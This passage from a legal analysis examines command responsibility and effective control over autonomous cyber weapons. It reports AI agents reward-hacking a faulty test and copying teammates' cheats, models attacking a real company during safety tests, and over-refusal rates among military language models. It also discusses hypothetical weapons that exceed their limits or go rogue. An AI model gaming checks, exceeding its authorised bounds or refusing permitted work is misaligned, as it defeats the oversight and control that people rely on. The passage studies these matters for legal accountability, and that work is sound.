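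Heller (2025) insisted in his response, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, that his claim was empirical. He argued that a state should use an autonomous weapon only where it can show that the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers would. He thought that weapons might soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He accepted that testing cannot cover every situation in war, but pointed out that training soldiers cannot either. He added that machines can train on far more situations than soldiers can, and that exercises cannot realistically reproduce the fear of death.

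The classifier example partly supports both sides. Bo is right that good test results can be misleading, even when the error rates stay the same. But human operators picking out 100 military hosts from 10,000 would face the same base rate, and might do no better. Heller's argument about fear is less persuasive for cyber operations, because operators usually work far from the fighting.

Whether a weapon makes more mistakes than a human operator does not decide whether a commander has effective control over it. A commander may have full control over a careless operator in the next room but none over a very accurate weapon on a closed network. Bo's point about linked errors is more useful because it bears on who could have prevented the harm. In the Patriot case, the crew fired, but other people had written the classification criteria and trained the crew to trust those criteria. Bo notes that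 people blamed the pilots after some aviation accidents even though automated systems had taken over much of the control. A court could make the same mistake by assuming that the commander closest to a weapon was the person able to correct it.

### A malfunctioning chain of command

The trial judges in Bemba gave a weak or malfunctioning chain of command as another possible sign that a commander lacks control. In version B, the commander gave a lawful order, but the weapon misapplied it and attacked a hospital. A malfunctioning chain of command may describe this better than disobedience does, because a chain of command can break down without anyone refusing an order.

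If so, Buchan and Tsagourias gain little by showing that the weapon did not disobey, because the case may still belong to another category that counts against control.

They could answer that a chain of command consists of the links between superiors and subordinates, and that those links worked because the order reached the weapon intact. The weapon then misread the network. When a soldier receives a clear order and mistakes an ambulance for a tank, nobody says the chain of command has broken down.

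This is a good answer when the fault lies in the classification alone, but a weaker one when it lies in the communication between the commander and the weapon. A commander who receives false reports cannot supervise, and an intelligence unit that supplies an out-of-date network map fails everyone who relies on the map. The Patriot battery also had this problem. Some of its communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace than they should have had.

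Buchan and Tsagourias recognise that programming mistakes can "reverberate to the command and control level" when programmers work outside the chain of command. Suppose a contractor changes the target description without telling the commander. The weapon then applies a description the commander has never seen. The chain of command is defective in this case, even though every message arrived and the software ran correctly.

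Because the factor is only evidence, a court would still have to consider how serious the malfunction was. One bad map does not show that a commander lacked control, especially if the commander could have checked it. A system in which the commander never learns what the weapon is looking for is much stronger evidence of a lack of control.

### An error in every copy

Identical copies of a weapon are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions. Opus 4.7, for example, attacked the same real company in all four runs. Soldiers usually make different mistakes. One may mistake an ambulance for a tank while the soldier beside him sees the red cross.

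This can weaken control during an attack. If a commander sends 20 copies into 20 networks like the live one in the example, they will wrongly flag about 3,960 civilian hosts in total, possibly before anyone has read the first report. Replacing a faulty copy with another would achieve nothing, and having one copy check another's work would help little because both would tend to miss the same things.

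A shared error is also easier to correct once someone has found it. Engineers can study one copy's log, reproduce the fault and send the same patch to all the others. The commander may also be able to withdraw every copy with a single command. If soldiers keep misidentifying ambulances, by contrast, their commander has to retrain each of them, and some will forget what they learned.

This advantage depends on whether the commander can reach the copies, and a patch can't be sent to a weapon on a closed network. Copies that continue to learn after launch may also come to differ, so that a correction that works on one fails on another. A patch can also introduce a new error into every copy that receives it.

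A court that looks at each strike separately could therefore find that the commander lacked effective control over the first copies' strikes, because they happened before anyone could have discovered the fault. It could still find that the commander had effective control over strikes by copies that were within reach an hour later.

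## Weapons that choose targets within set limits, and weapons that exceed them

In version C, the commander set limits by naming the type of target and the conditions for attacking it, and the weapon chose the machines within those limits. Suppose it found nine servers that fit the description and disabled six.

Buchan and Tsagourias place such choices within the commander's framework of command and control because the choices are consistent with the instructions, even though nobody told the weapon to attack those six machines. They quote British military doctrine from 2017, according to which an autonomous aircraft's overall activity will be predictable, though its individual actions may not be.

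They add that, depending on the circumstances, there may still be questions about the degree of effective control. They do not say which circumstances, but elsewhere they list what a highly autonomous weapon can decide: which targets to attack, when and how to attack them, whether to attack them again, and when to move on. A weapon that decides all of this leaves the commander with less to decide than a weapon that only picks machines from a group.

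Another reason to leave the question open is that the limits show what the commander authorised, but not whether the commander could have stopped an attack. If one of the six servers also controlled a field hospital's oxygen supply, attacking it would still fit the order exactly, but the commander would need a way to halt the attack.

### Orders that leave the means to a subordinate

Armies already give people orders of this kind under an approach called mission command. The commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the Prussian army and notes that NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command. Subordinates are supposed to show "disciplined initiative", acting independently but within the commander's intent.

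A captain ordered to hold a bridge until dawn decides where to put the guns. That freedom hardly suggests that the colonel has lost control, since the colonel can still recall, replace or punish the captain. The comparison supports Buchan and Tsagourias, as long as the commander has similar powers over the weapon.

But the captain also understands what the order leaves out, such as that "hold the bridge" is not permission to fire on refugees who start to cross it. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce a 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command can apply to machines. In that assessment, competence and the acceptance of risk can apply, mutual trust cannot, and the answer for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative is "yes and no". Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine is more likely to misinterpret its orders and exceed its bounds as its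 surroundings become more complex.

### How wide the limits can be

A commander can leave more or less of the choice to a weapon, as three versions of the same order show.

| Order | What the weapon chooses | What people can check before launch |
|---|---|---|
| A listed target: "Disable the machines at these 12 addresses" | When and how to attack each one | Every machine on the list |
| A described type: "Disable the brigade's logistics servers on this network before 6 a.m." | Which machines to attack | The description, and the machines it picks out in tests |
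| A bare goal: "Stop supplies from reaching the brigade" | What kind of thing to attack, and which ones | Very little apart from the goal |

A list of targets can be out of date, and a description of targets depends on the weapon's ability to recognise what fits it. A goal alone, such as disrupting a brigade's supplies, has a further problem because many things help to supply a brigade, including a fuel company's payment system and the cranes at a port. The weapon could attack any of them unless something else in its design prevented this.

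No court has decided how wide a weapon's limits can be before they stop being a form of control. One practical test is whether people can review everything the limits allow the weapon to attack. Officers and lawyers can check 40 machines before launch but not 40,000, and if the weapon is given only a goal, they have no defined group of machines to check. Another test is whether the commander can correctly name something the weapon will not attack, even if it misclassifies what it finds. A weapon confined to one isolated network passes this test for every machine outside that network.

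The width of a weapon's limits does not by itself determine whether a commander has effective control over it. A commander who gives a weapon only a goal, but watches it closely and can halt it in time, has the material ability to prevent a crime. One who sends a weapon after 12 listed machines on a closed network may have no such ability after launch, although far less is likely to go wrong. Wide limits matter because they make the commander depend almost entirely on being able to halt the weapon.

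### NotPetya

Stuxnet's makers designed it to sabotage only controllers with a very specific configuration. NotPetya, which struck on 27 June 2017, had no comparable limit. It was destructive software disguised as ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. NotPetya's makers built it so that victims could not recover their data even if they paid.

The attackers spread NotPetya through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. According to Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), in *NotPetya*, about 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses used the program to pay their taxes. The attackers broke into the developer's systems and hid a backdoor in the program's updates. The security company ESET found the backdoor in three updates from that spring, the last released five days before the attack.

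NotPetya spread from the first infected computer to others without a human approving each step. It used EternalBlue, a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, to enter Windows machines that lacked a security patch. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to enter machines that had the patch.

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. From there, NotPetya spread through the company's worldwide network and paralysed 17 of its 76 ports. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the network. The attack knocked out all but one of the roughly 150 servers that controlled access to Maersk's systems. A power cut had taken the remaining server, in Ghana, offline, and employees flew its data to Britain. The company rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but full recovery took nearly two months.

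Maersk's chairman put its costs at $250 million to $300 million. The drug maker Merck lost $870 million, FedEx $400 million and the food company Mondelēz nearly $190 million. The White House estimated total damage at $10 billion, more than five times these losses combined. CyOTE's *NotPetya Malware Attack on AP Moller-Maersk 2017* (2025) counts victims in at least 65 countries, although about 80 per cent of the affected systems were in Ukraine, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*.

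Hospitals were among the victims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* reports that Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost its cardiology, radiology, surgery and other computer systems for about a week.

NotPetya had one limit on its spread. ESET's *TeleBots are back* (2017) reported that it used EternalBlue only against machines on the same local network. But companies abroad had private connections to branches or partners in Ukraine, and NotPetya reached them that way, so a limit defined by networks did little to confine the damage to one country.

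The attackers could have released NotPetya only at chosen organisations, though they would also have needed to stop it from spreading to others. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) found that the backdoor collected the official identification number of each organisation using M.E.Doc, so the attackers could tell exactly whose computers they had entered.

The White House called the NotPetya attack "reckless and indiscriminate", according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). In October 2020, a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused four of them of developing parts of the malware. The charges are for computer intrusion, fraud and identity theft, not war crimes, and nobody has proved them in court.

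In a war crimes case over NotPetya, prosecutors could charge the officers' superior with failing to control them, or charge the people who released such an indiscriminate worm with intentionally attacking civilians. Neither charge would require treating the worm as a subordinate.

### Advance control directives

If a commander cannot supervise a weapon while it runs, careful decisions beforehand might partly make up for the lack of supervision. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders record these decisions in an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

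A directive would describe the system, the conditions it may operate in and the missions it may carry out. It would also state the commander's goals and attitude to risk, divide responsibility between the commander and the manufacturer, and specify what records the system must keep. Before signing it, the commander would work through simulations with lawyers and technical experts. For a fast system, such as one for cyber defence, they would slow the simulation down so that people could examine each decision.

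Devitt counts autonomous counter-cyber operations among the less controversial uses, where the environment is more certain and unintended harm is less likely. That may be true on a military's own network, but a commander who sends a weapon into someone else's network knows much less about what is there.

The medical model also has a poor record. Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways nobody planned for. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they have planned for, and that it cannot change its mind or depart from what they authorised. This fairly describes simple scripted software, but it may not hold for a weapon that keeps learning or one built on a language model.

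Hepworth and colleagues take the phrase "meaningful human command" from Devitt but use it differently. Devitt expects that orders to machines will be far more detailed than orders to people, with many options and decision paths planned in advance. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to state their intent and let the machine work out the rest. They argue that direct human control wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on communication links that an enemy can disrupt.

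They illustrate this with a fictional robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it.

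Hepworth and colleagues regard this as good mission command, and for an ambulance it probably is. It would be dangerous in a weapon, which should stay within its limits if a request to exceed them goes unanswered. Suppose the weapon in version C detects that some of the brigade's servers are on a neighbouring civilian network, cannot reach the commander for permission, and attacks them there. The attack would still serve the commander's aim, but it would cross the boundary that was supposed to protect civilians, and approval afterwards would not protect them.

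Command through intent also does not satisfy Article 28 by itself, because the prosecution would still have to prove effective control. An advance control directive would be good evidence of what the commander authorised and understood. It might also be evidence of effective control, but that depends on whether control before launch counts, which is unsettled.

### Rogue weapons

A rogue weapon, like the one in version D that attacks a railway's ticketing system, pursues a goal outside the framework of command. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that its acts are also outside the commander's effective control, so command responsibility cannot arise.

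But a separate goal does not prove a lack of control. Soldiers who rob a house are pursuing a goal of their own, but their commander may still be liable if he could have stopped or punished them. Hadžihasanović lacked effective control over the El Mujahedin detachment because he could not make it release its hostages. The detachment's separate aims would not have been enough to show this. By contrast, a commander who notices the weapon in the railway's system and can shut it down has the material ability to prevent further damage. Buchan and Tsagourias's conclusion is sound for a rogue weapon that nobody can stop, which may be the kind they have in mind.

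Their categories also don't cover the weapon that follows the brigade's servers onto a civilian network. It has exceeded its limits, but its goal is still the commander's and it has not misclassified anything. A court would have to decide such a case by asking what the commander could have done.

Observers also have to infer a weapon's goal from its behaviour, and they can easily be wrong. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant, as if it had grown attached to him, because a quirk in its programming gives too much weight to familiar data. Similarly, a weapon that repeatedly attacks railways might appear to have its own agenda when its programmers had rewarded it for disrupting deliveries.

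### How an investigator could tell the difference

Suppose investigators know only that the weapon shut down the ticketing system. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **A misapplied order.** The weapon classified the ticketing servers as the brigade's logistics servers.
- **Limits that were too loose.** The commander had told the weapon to stop supplies from reaching the brigade, and the railway carried some of them.
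- **A rogue weapon.** The weapon had not mistaken the servers for the brigade's, and no instruction covered them.

The investigators would start with the order and the limits. If these allowed an attack on the railway, the weapon chose its target within its limits, even though the commander may regret the result. A vague order can therefore authorise an attack that would be rogue under a precise one.

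To separate the other two explanations, the investigators could check how the weapon had classified the servers, then run it again on a copy of the network with the correct information. If it leaves the ticketing system alone, the problem was probably a processing error. If it still attacks, wrong information was not the cause, and they would have to look at its objective and instructions.

This requires the weapon's logs, a copy of the weapon as it was at the time, and a good reconstruction of the network. Investigators may have none of these if the weapon erased itself, and a weapon that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did then.

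Good records may not settle the matter either. Anthropic had transcripts of its models' break-ins during safety tests, but its explanation changed within months. It first stressed false information, then found biased reasoning. There are also two explanations for NotPetya's spread. ESET concluded that its makers had underestimated how far it would spread and that it "went out of control". Steinberg and colleagues suggest that Russia meant to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, in which case Maersk was the sort of victim the attackers wanted. Since NotPetya also hit the Russian state companies Rosneft and Gazprom, its limits were probably too loose under either explanation.

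### Whether the category rewards giving up control

If commanders are not liable for what rogue weapons do, they have a reason to set narrow limits on paper and then launch a weapon that nobody can stop. Any attack outside the limits would count as rogue, and the commander could truthfully say there was no way to prevent it. A commander who had kept a working override would be worse off at trial, because the override is evidence of control.

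Basing liability on what the commander could do, rather than on whether the weapon was rogue, removes part of this incentive. A commander with a working override could not escape liability merely because the weapon had exceeded its set limits. But a commander who chose a weapon without an override might still escape liability, much like the leaders of undisciplined troops whom Newton and Kuhlman wanted to make liable.

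A court could still convict such a commander in two ways. It could decide that control before launch counts, or it could find that the launch was itself an intentional attack on civilians. The second is much harder to prove against a commander who set sensible limits and believed they would hold.

### Refusals by AI models

Buchan and Tsagourias distinguish between disobeying an order and processing information differently. This distinction works well for a faulty classifier, but it is less convincing for software built on large language models, which can take orders in ordinary language and which developers train to decline some requests.

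In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) at EdgeRunner AI, a company that develops military models, put 221 questions written by US Army veterans to 31 public models. The models refused between 25.8 and 98.2 per cent of the questions. Some also avoided answering up to 21.3 per cent without openly refusing.

These rates are high partly because the veterans chose realistic questions that a model was likely to refuse. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another test of models on military questions, no model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the time. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8 per cent of the veterans' questions but only 1.3 per cent of those in *ARMOR 2025*. The few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to concern serious matters, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they should treat detainees.

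Both tests show that software can receive a request and decline it, which looks much like the operator's behaviour in version A. The tests used questions, so they don't show how often a weapon would refuse an order to attack. A court could assess control without answering the harder question of whether the model "understood" the request as a soldier would.

For that purpose, what the weapon refuses matters more. A weapon that refuses to attack a hospital has prevented a crime, and its refusal is no more evidence against control than a soldier's refusal to shoot prisoners. Refusing an order to stop would be a much more serious problem. Neither test measured this.

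### Agents that disregard a rule

A system can also accept a task and then ignore one of its rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents had to solve programming problems with a faulty automatic test that correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test. They could instead submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

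Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Marking a cheat as rejected helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

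These agents broke a rule in their instructions. In their written reasoning, they often justified this by the earlier acceptance, which suggests that they treated it as permission. Vaid cautions that such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour. The record also showed the agents a method that worked, which may explain why many copied even cheats that had been rejected.

The results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model. He notes that in a different study, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

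These experiments are a weak basis for predicting how a cyber weapon would behave in a war, but they show that Buchan and Tsagourias's account does not cover every kind of software. When an agent has a clear rule and breaks it because a teammate did, "disregard" describes its behavior more naturally than "processed the information differently".

A commander who tested only one copy of a weapon might conclude that it nearly always followed instructions, and then find that a group of copies behaved differently. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in Vaid's teams, but 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if a cheat had already been accepted into the record. A written instruction to spare hospitals is therefore a weaker limit than a technical barrier that keeps the weapon off a hospital's network even if it disregards its instructions.

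### Restrictions set by developers

A model's refusals often result from choices its developer made. EdgeRunner adapted one of its models from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for military use, but the adapted model refused 96.7 per cent of the veterans' questions, almost the same as the original's 97 per cent. A commander may therefore acquire a weapon with restrictions that nobody in the armed forces chose. One sign that a commander lacks control is that another authority has exclusive control over the forces, and the developer might seem to be that authority.

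A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 raised a similar issue. Bechrakis's *Code of War* recounts that Anthropic would not let its model Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge blocked the designation in March, but in September an appeals court upheld a designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

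Bechrakis argues that company policies and procurement contracts increasingly shape how armed forces can use AI, which makes responsibility harder to assign. She points out that these policies can change, as when OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in 2024.

But a developer that forbids certain uses of its model has influence over the model, not exclusive control over the weapon, because it does not choose the targets, launch the weapon or decide when to withdraw it. Its restrictions may stop the commander from carrying out an attack, but they do not reduce the commander's ability to prevent crimes, which is what Article 28 is concerned with.

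The answer could change if the developer kept the power to alter the model during an operation, or if the developer's restrictions prevented the commander from correcting or stopping the weapon. The developer would then resemble a programmer outside the chain of command who can still alter the code. Even so, the commander would lack effective control only if the developer's power left the commander no practical way to prevent or repress the crime.

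## Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Comparing a misapplied order with disobedience assumes that a weapon can be a subordinate under Article 28, as a soldier can. If it cannot, a commander with complete control over a weapon may still not be liable under command responsibility for failing to use that control.

Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that the doctrine rests on a relationship between human beings, but argue that the relationship between a commander and an autonomous cyber weapon is similar enough for it to apply. They argue that soldiers are subordinates because they work inside an organised system of command and control. This system includes people, equipment, facilities, procedures such as training, and the legal authority to give orders. The commander uses it to plan operations, gather information, supervise, and correct mistakes. Soldiers make their own decisions within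 limits set by the system. An autonomous cyber weapon does the same, so Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that it can also be a subordinate.

On this view, a weapon can be a subordinate without rank, loyalty or a conscience. But a guided missile also belongs to the commander's system, and nobody calls it a subordinate. An autonomous weapon differs mainly because it makes targeting decisions that the commander has not made. The analogy therefore depends on whether making such decisions is enough to make a weapon a subordinate.

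### Spadaro's objections

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that a weapon is not a subordinate, starting with the wording of the treaties. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, one of the first treaty provisions on command responsibility, refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control. Article 28 of the Rome Statute refers to "forces", which Spadaro takes to mean organised armed forces, groups and units. The trial judges in Bemba seem to have read the word the same way, because their list of factors for effective control mentions weapons separately, as part of the means to wage war.

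Spadaro also objects that several of the Bemba factors, such as ideology, promotion and discipline, make sense only for humans. This is not a serious problem for the analogy, since no single factor is essential. Her objection to the factors that do fit is stronger. A commander can withdraw any weapon, replace it or restrict where it operates, so if these powers made an autonomous weapon a subordinate, they would make a torpedo one too.

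Commanders train soldiers to obey the laws of war. Spadaro cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who points out that such training assumes common sense, basic morality and an ability to apply general rules to new situations. Spadaro also objects that a weapon has neither common sense nor morality, and that a commander cannot deter it with the threat of punishment if training fails.

The argument about deterrence still holds, but the argument about training was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. Developers train language models to follow general rules, and the models can apply them to situations that nobody listed in advance. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a faulty test every time it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and fear of punishment can hardly explain this. But many other agents in those experiments cheated, so such training is far from reliable.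 The developer also usually trains the model, whereas commanders are responsible for training their own soldiers.

Spadaro's most basic objection is that controlling a tool differs in kind from controlling a person. A commander can delegate authority to a captain because the captain answers for how he uses it, while the commander keeps a duty to supervise him. A weapon cannot answer for anything, so a commander who launches one has not delegated authority in this sense. Spadaro quotes the international lawyer Marco Sassòli, who describes soldiers as subjects of the law and weapons as objects. On this view, a weapon does not become more like a soldier as its autonomy increases.

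This difference affects how much fault the prosecution has to prove. If a soldier shoots prisoners, both the soldier and the commander who let it happen have done wrong. If a commander's artillery hits a hospital, the court asks what he intended and knew when he gave the order to fire, not whether he supervised the gun properly. Under the ICC's default rule, carelessness is not enough to convict him. But if the law treated an autonomous weapon as a subordinate, a court could convict its commander if the prosecution showed that he should have known what it would do. Judges would then be lowering the standard of fault for one kind of weapon without the agreement of the states that wrote the Rome Statute.

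Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that a gun does not select its targets. An autonomous weapon, like an armed soldier, may select the wrong target while the commander is not paying attention, and command responsibility exists partly to make commanders guard against that risk. This is a good argument for giving commanders a similar duty towards autonomous weapons, but it is less persuasive as an interpretation of Article 28, which is about crimes committed by forces.

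### Whether control requires the power to punish

Spadaro also argues that a commander's inability to punish a weapon rules out effective control. Because software cannot be disciplined or prosecuted, she argues, a commander could never repress crimes or submit the matter to the competent authorities, which are two of the three duties under Article 28. Since effective control means the material ability to carry out these duties, she concludes that a commander and a weapon cannot have a superior-subordinate relationship.

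The definition of effective control does not support this conclusion, because it joins the three abilities with "or", so any one of them is enough. A commander who can shut down the weapon before it attacks the hospital can prevent the crime, even if no one could punish the weapon afterwards.

Spadaro relies on a different passage in the Bemba trial judgment, where the judges described three separate duties and held that a commander may be liable for breaching any of them. But Article 28 requires only measures within the commander's power, so a commander does not breach a duty by failing to do something impossible.

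A commander may also be able to repress a weapon's wrongful acts, if "repress" covers patching or withdrawing the weapon, as Buchan and Tsagourias suggest. Spadaro responds that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon hardly serves any of the usual aims of punishment (retribution, incapacitation, deterrence and rehabilitation). She is right about retribution and deterrence, but deactivating a weapon does incapacitate it, and a successful patch does roughly what rehabilitation is supposed to do.

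The law punishes some things that are not human. Spadaro acknowledges that American courts can fine a corporation or suspend its licence to operate. But these penalties also affect the corporation's owners and managers, whereas patching a weapon need not affect anyone.

A weapon can never be punished in the ordinary sense, which is better evidence for Spadaro's broader claim that Article 28 is about people. Some commanders of human forces cannot punish them either, as Hadžihasanović could not punish the El Mujahedin detachment, but that depends on the circumstances. This difference suggests that the drafters of Article 28 did not have the relationship between a commander and a weapon in mind, even though a commander can meet the definition of effective control without being able to punish.

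### Whether a weapon can commit the underlying crime

Article 28 also requires an underlying crime, and most war crimes consist of a prohibited act and a mental element (mens rea). Spadaro argues that the subordinate must have committed the crime in full, including the mental element. Software cannot form intent, so on her view it cannot commit the underlying crime.

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a weapon can have mens rea in a functional sense. Article 30 of the Rome Statute treats knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will normally follow from an act. They argue that a weapon is aware of a circumstance when it senses or recognises it, and that it can be virtually certain of an attack's consequences because its code determines them. Spadaro objects that mens rea implies blame, which only humans can bear.

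Even if a court accepted this functional account, it would not help in version B, because the weapon had classified the servers as the brigade's. It may have "known" that it would disable them, but not that they belonged to a hospital. A human with the same beliefs would lack the knowledge that the war crime requires. The argument would work better for a weapon that correctly identified a hospital and attacked it anyway.

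Their second answer, which they prefer, is that the weapon does not need mens rea, because "crime" here can mean simply a wrongful act. One of their reasons is that commanders have to act before all the facts are known. Commanders must intervene when they suspect that a crime is about to happen, and investigate a crime even if they do not know who committed it. This is true of the duty to act, but a commander is liable only if a court later finds that there was a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias add that if nobody has to identify the perpetrators, their mens rea cannot be established. But if investigators find 20 prisoners shot with their hands tied, a court can infer that whoever shot them meant to do so.

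They also point out that courts have extended command responsibility to subordinates who only assist in crimes, and to inchoate crimes such as attempt, which the law punishes even if the intended harm never happens. But these offences have mental elements too. Someone guilty of attempted murder, for example, must have intended to kill.

### The mentally impaired soldier

Buchan and Tsagourias's main example is a soldier who kills civilians but lacks mens rea because of a mental impairment. They argue that his commander is still responsible for failing to prevent or repress the killing. By contrast, if a soldier kills a civilian in self-defence, the killing is justified and the commander is not responsible. They infer that the commander's liability depends on whether the act was wrongful, not on whether the subordinate was guilty.

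In many legal systems, self-defence is a justification, which makes the act lawful, whereas insanity is an excuse, which leaves the act wrong but the person blameless. Spadaro cites the legal scholar Chantal Meloni, who holds that a superior can be liable for failing to prevent or report an excused subordinate's crime, but not for failing to punish a subordinate who cannot lawfully be punished. Spadaro replies that excuses apply only in exceptional circumstances, whereas a machine can never form the required mental element.

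Another problem with the example is that mental illness can affect responsibility in two ways. One soldier may know that he is shooting prisoners, and intend to, but be too ill to understand that it is wrong. He has mens rea, but also an excuse. Another may be so deluded that he thinks the prisoners are armed attackers, and so may lack mens rea altogether. Meloni's argument clearly covers the first soldier, but the weapon in version B is more like the second, because it did not recognise what it was attacking.

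| Case | Harm to protected people | Knowledge of who they are | Blame for a war crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier shoots prisoners | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A soldier too ill to understand that it is wrong shoots prisoners | Yes | Yes | No |
| A soldier attacks an ambulance that he mistakes for a tank | Yes | No | No |
| The weapon in version B shuts down a hospital's servers | Yes | No | No |

Heller's soldier, who attacks an ambulance by mistake and so commits no war crime, is an even closer parallel. If a wrongful act were enough, his commander could be liable for the mistake even though the soldier committed no crime. That rule might be reasonable for a commander who foresaw the mistake and did nothing, but it would change the law for human soldiers as well as for weapons.

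The wrongful act would also be hard to define without referring to anyone's state of mind. The relevant war crime is *intentionally* directing an attack against civilians. IHL does not prohibit every attack that harms civilians, so the harm to the hospital's patients does not by itself show that the attack was unlawful.

### Liability for the crime or for neglect of duty

Buchan and Tsagourias's most important reason for accepting a wrongful act is the nature of command responsibility. They prefer the view that a commander is guilty of neglecting a duty to prevent and repress crimes, not of the subordinate's crime itself.

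If the commander is liable for the subordinate's crime, the prosecution has a weak case in version B, because the weapon has not committed a crime. The prosecution could argue more strongly on the neglect view that the commander had a duty to protect the hospital from attacks by anything under his or her command, whether a malicious soldier, a deluded one or a machine.

Buchan and Tsagourias have good arguments for the neglect view. It is fairer, because commanders answer for their own failures rather than for other people's crimes. It gives Article 28 a separate purpose, since Article 25 already covers people who take part in crimes. It also better explains the case of a commander who learns of a massacre the next day and covers it up, because that commander has failed in a duty but cannot have caused killings that were already over.

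That last example is awkward because Article 28 requires the crimes to be "a result" of the commander's failure to exercise control properly. ICC judges in the Bemba case disagreed about what this means. Monageng and Hofmański required a high probability that the crimes would not have happened if the commander had done his duty. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison thought no causal link was necessary.

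The word "for" in Article 28 also supports liability for the subordinate's crime, as Buchan and Tsagourias concede. Spadaro cites a leading commentary on the Rome Statute, by Roberta Arnold and Miles Jackson, which concludes that most scholars and judges take this view of the current doctrine.

Even if a court accepted the neglect view, Buchan and Tsagourias would still need it to decide that the commander's duty also covers wrongful acts that are not crimes. In *Halilović*, the trial judges measured a commander's failure to act against the gravity of the subordinates' crimes, so they still assumed that there were crimes.

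Spadaro thinks this would be unfair. Critics already complain that command responsibility punishes people for crimes that others committed, when they themselves merely failed to act, and she argues that extending it to machines would make this worse. Crootof, whom she quotes, considers it unjust to hold commanders criminally liable for a weapon they can "neither predict nor punish". On the neglect view, the commander would be guilty only of his or her own failure, which answers part of this objection. The requirements of knowledge and control should also protect a commander who could have neither predicted nor prevented the attack.

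### Two positions from 2026

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, largely agrees with Spadaro. He considers AI systems tools without independent agency, intent or moral responsibility, and doubts that they can be subordinates. He also thinks that only legal persons capable of forming mens rea can commit the underlying crime, which currently excludes AI systems.

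However, Coco leaves room for the neglect view. He suggests that if lawyers came to treat superior responsibility as a separate offence of failing to act, it could develop into a broader duty to take feasible measures against certain crimes, including those involving AI systems. He warns that this could require significant legal development, whereas Buchan and Tsagourias think courts can already interpret the law in much this way.

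In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue that judges should treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". They focus mainly on decision-support systems such as Lavender and Gospel, which recommend targets to Israeli forces in Gaza. Under their proposal, commanders would "train" such a system by ensuring that people design, test and update it to comply with IHL. Commanders would also have to monitor the system and be able to override it. But any discipline would fall on the humans responsible, because the system has no agency.

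This avoids the problem of punishing a machine but weakens the analogy. If the commander has to discipline a human, that human looks like the real subordinate and the system looks like a tool. Decision-support systems leave the final decision to a human, who may have committed a crime that the commander should have prevented, but in version B no human approved the attack on the hospital.

Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders because they exercise authority over different parts of the system. This is hard to reconcile with the case law. A developer may have a great deal of influence over how a system selects targets, but the Čelebići appeal judges held that even substantial influence is not effective control.

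Their other proposal is to treat people who knowingly deploy a dangerous AI system as accessories to a "digital co-perpetrator". They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons and other support to the group that carried it out. But the people Katanga helped shared a criminal purpose, and the weapon in version B had none. As Coco points out, the relevant provision of the Rome Statute refers to a "group of persons", which makes it difficult to apply to a highly autonomous system.

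### Psychological evidence

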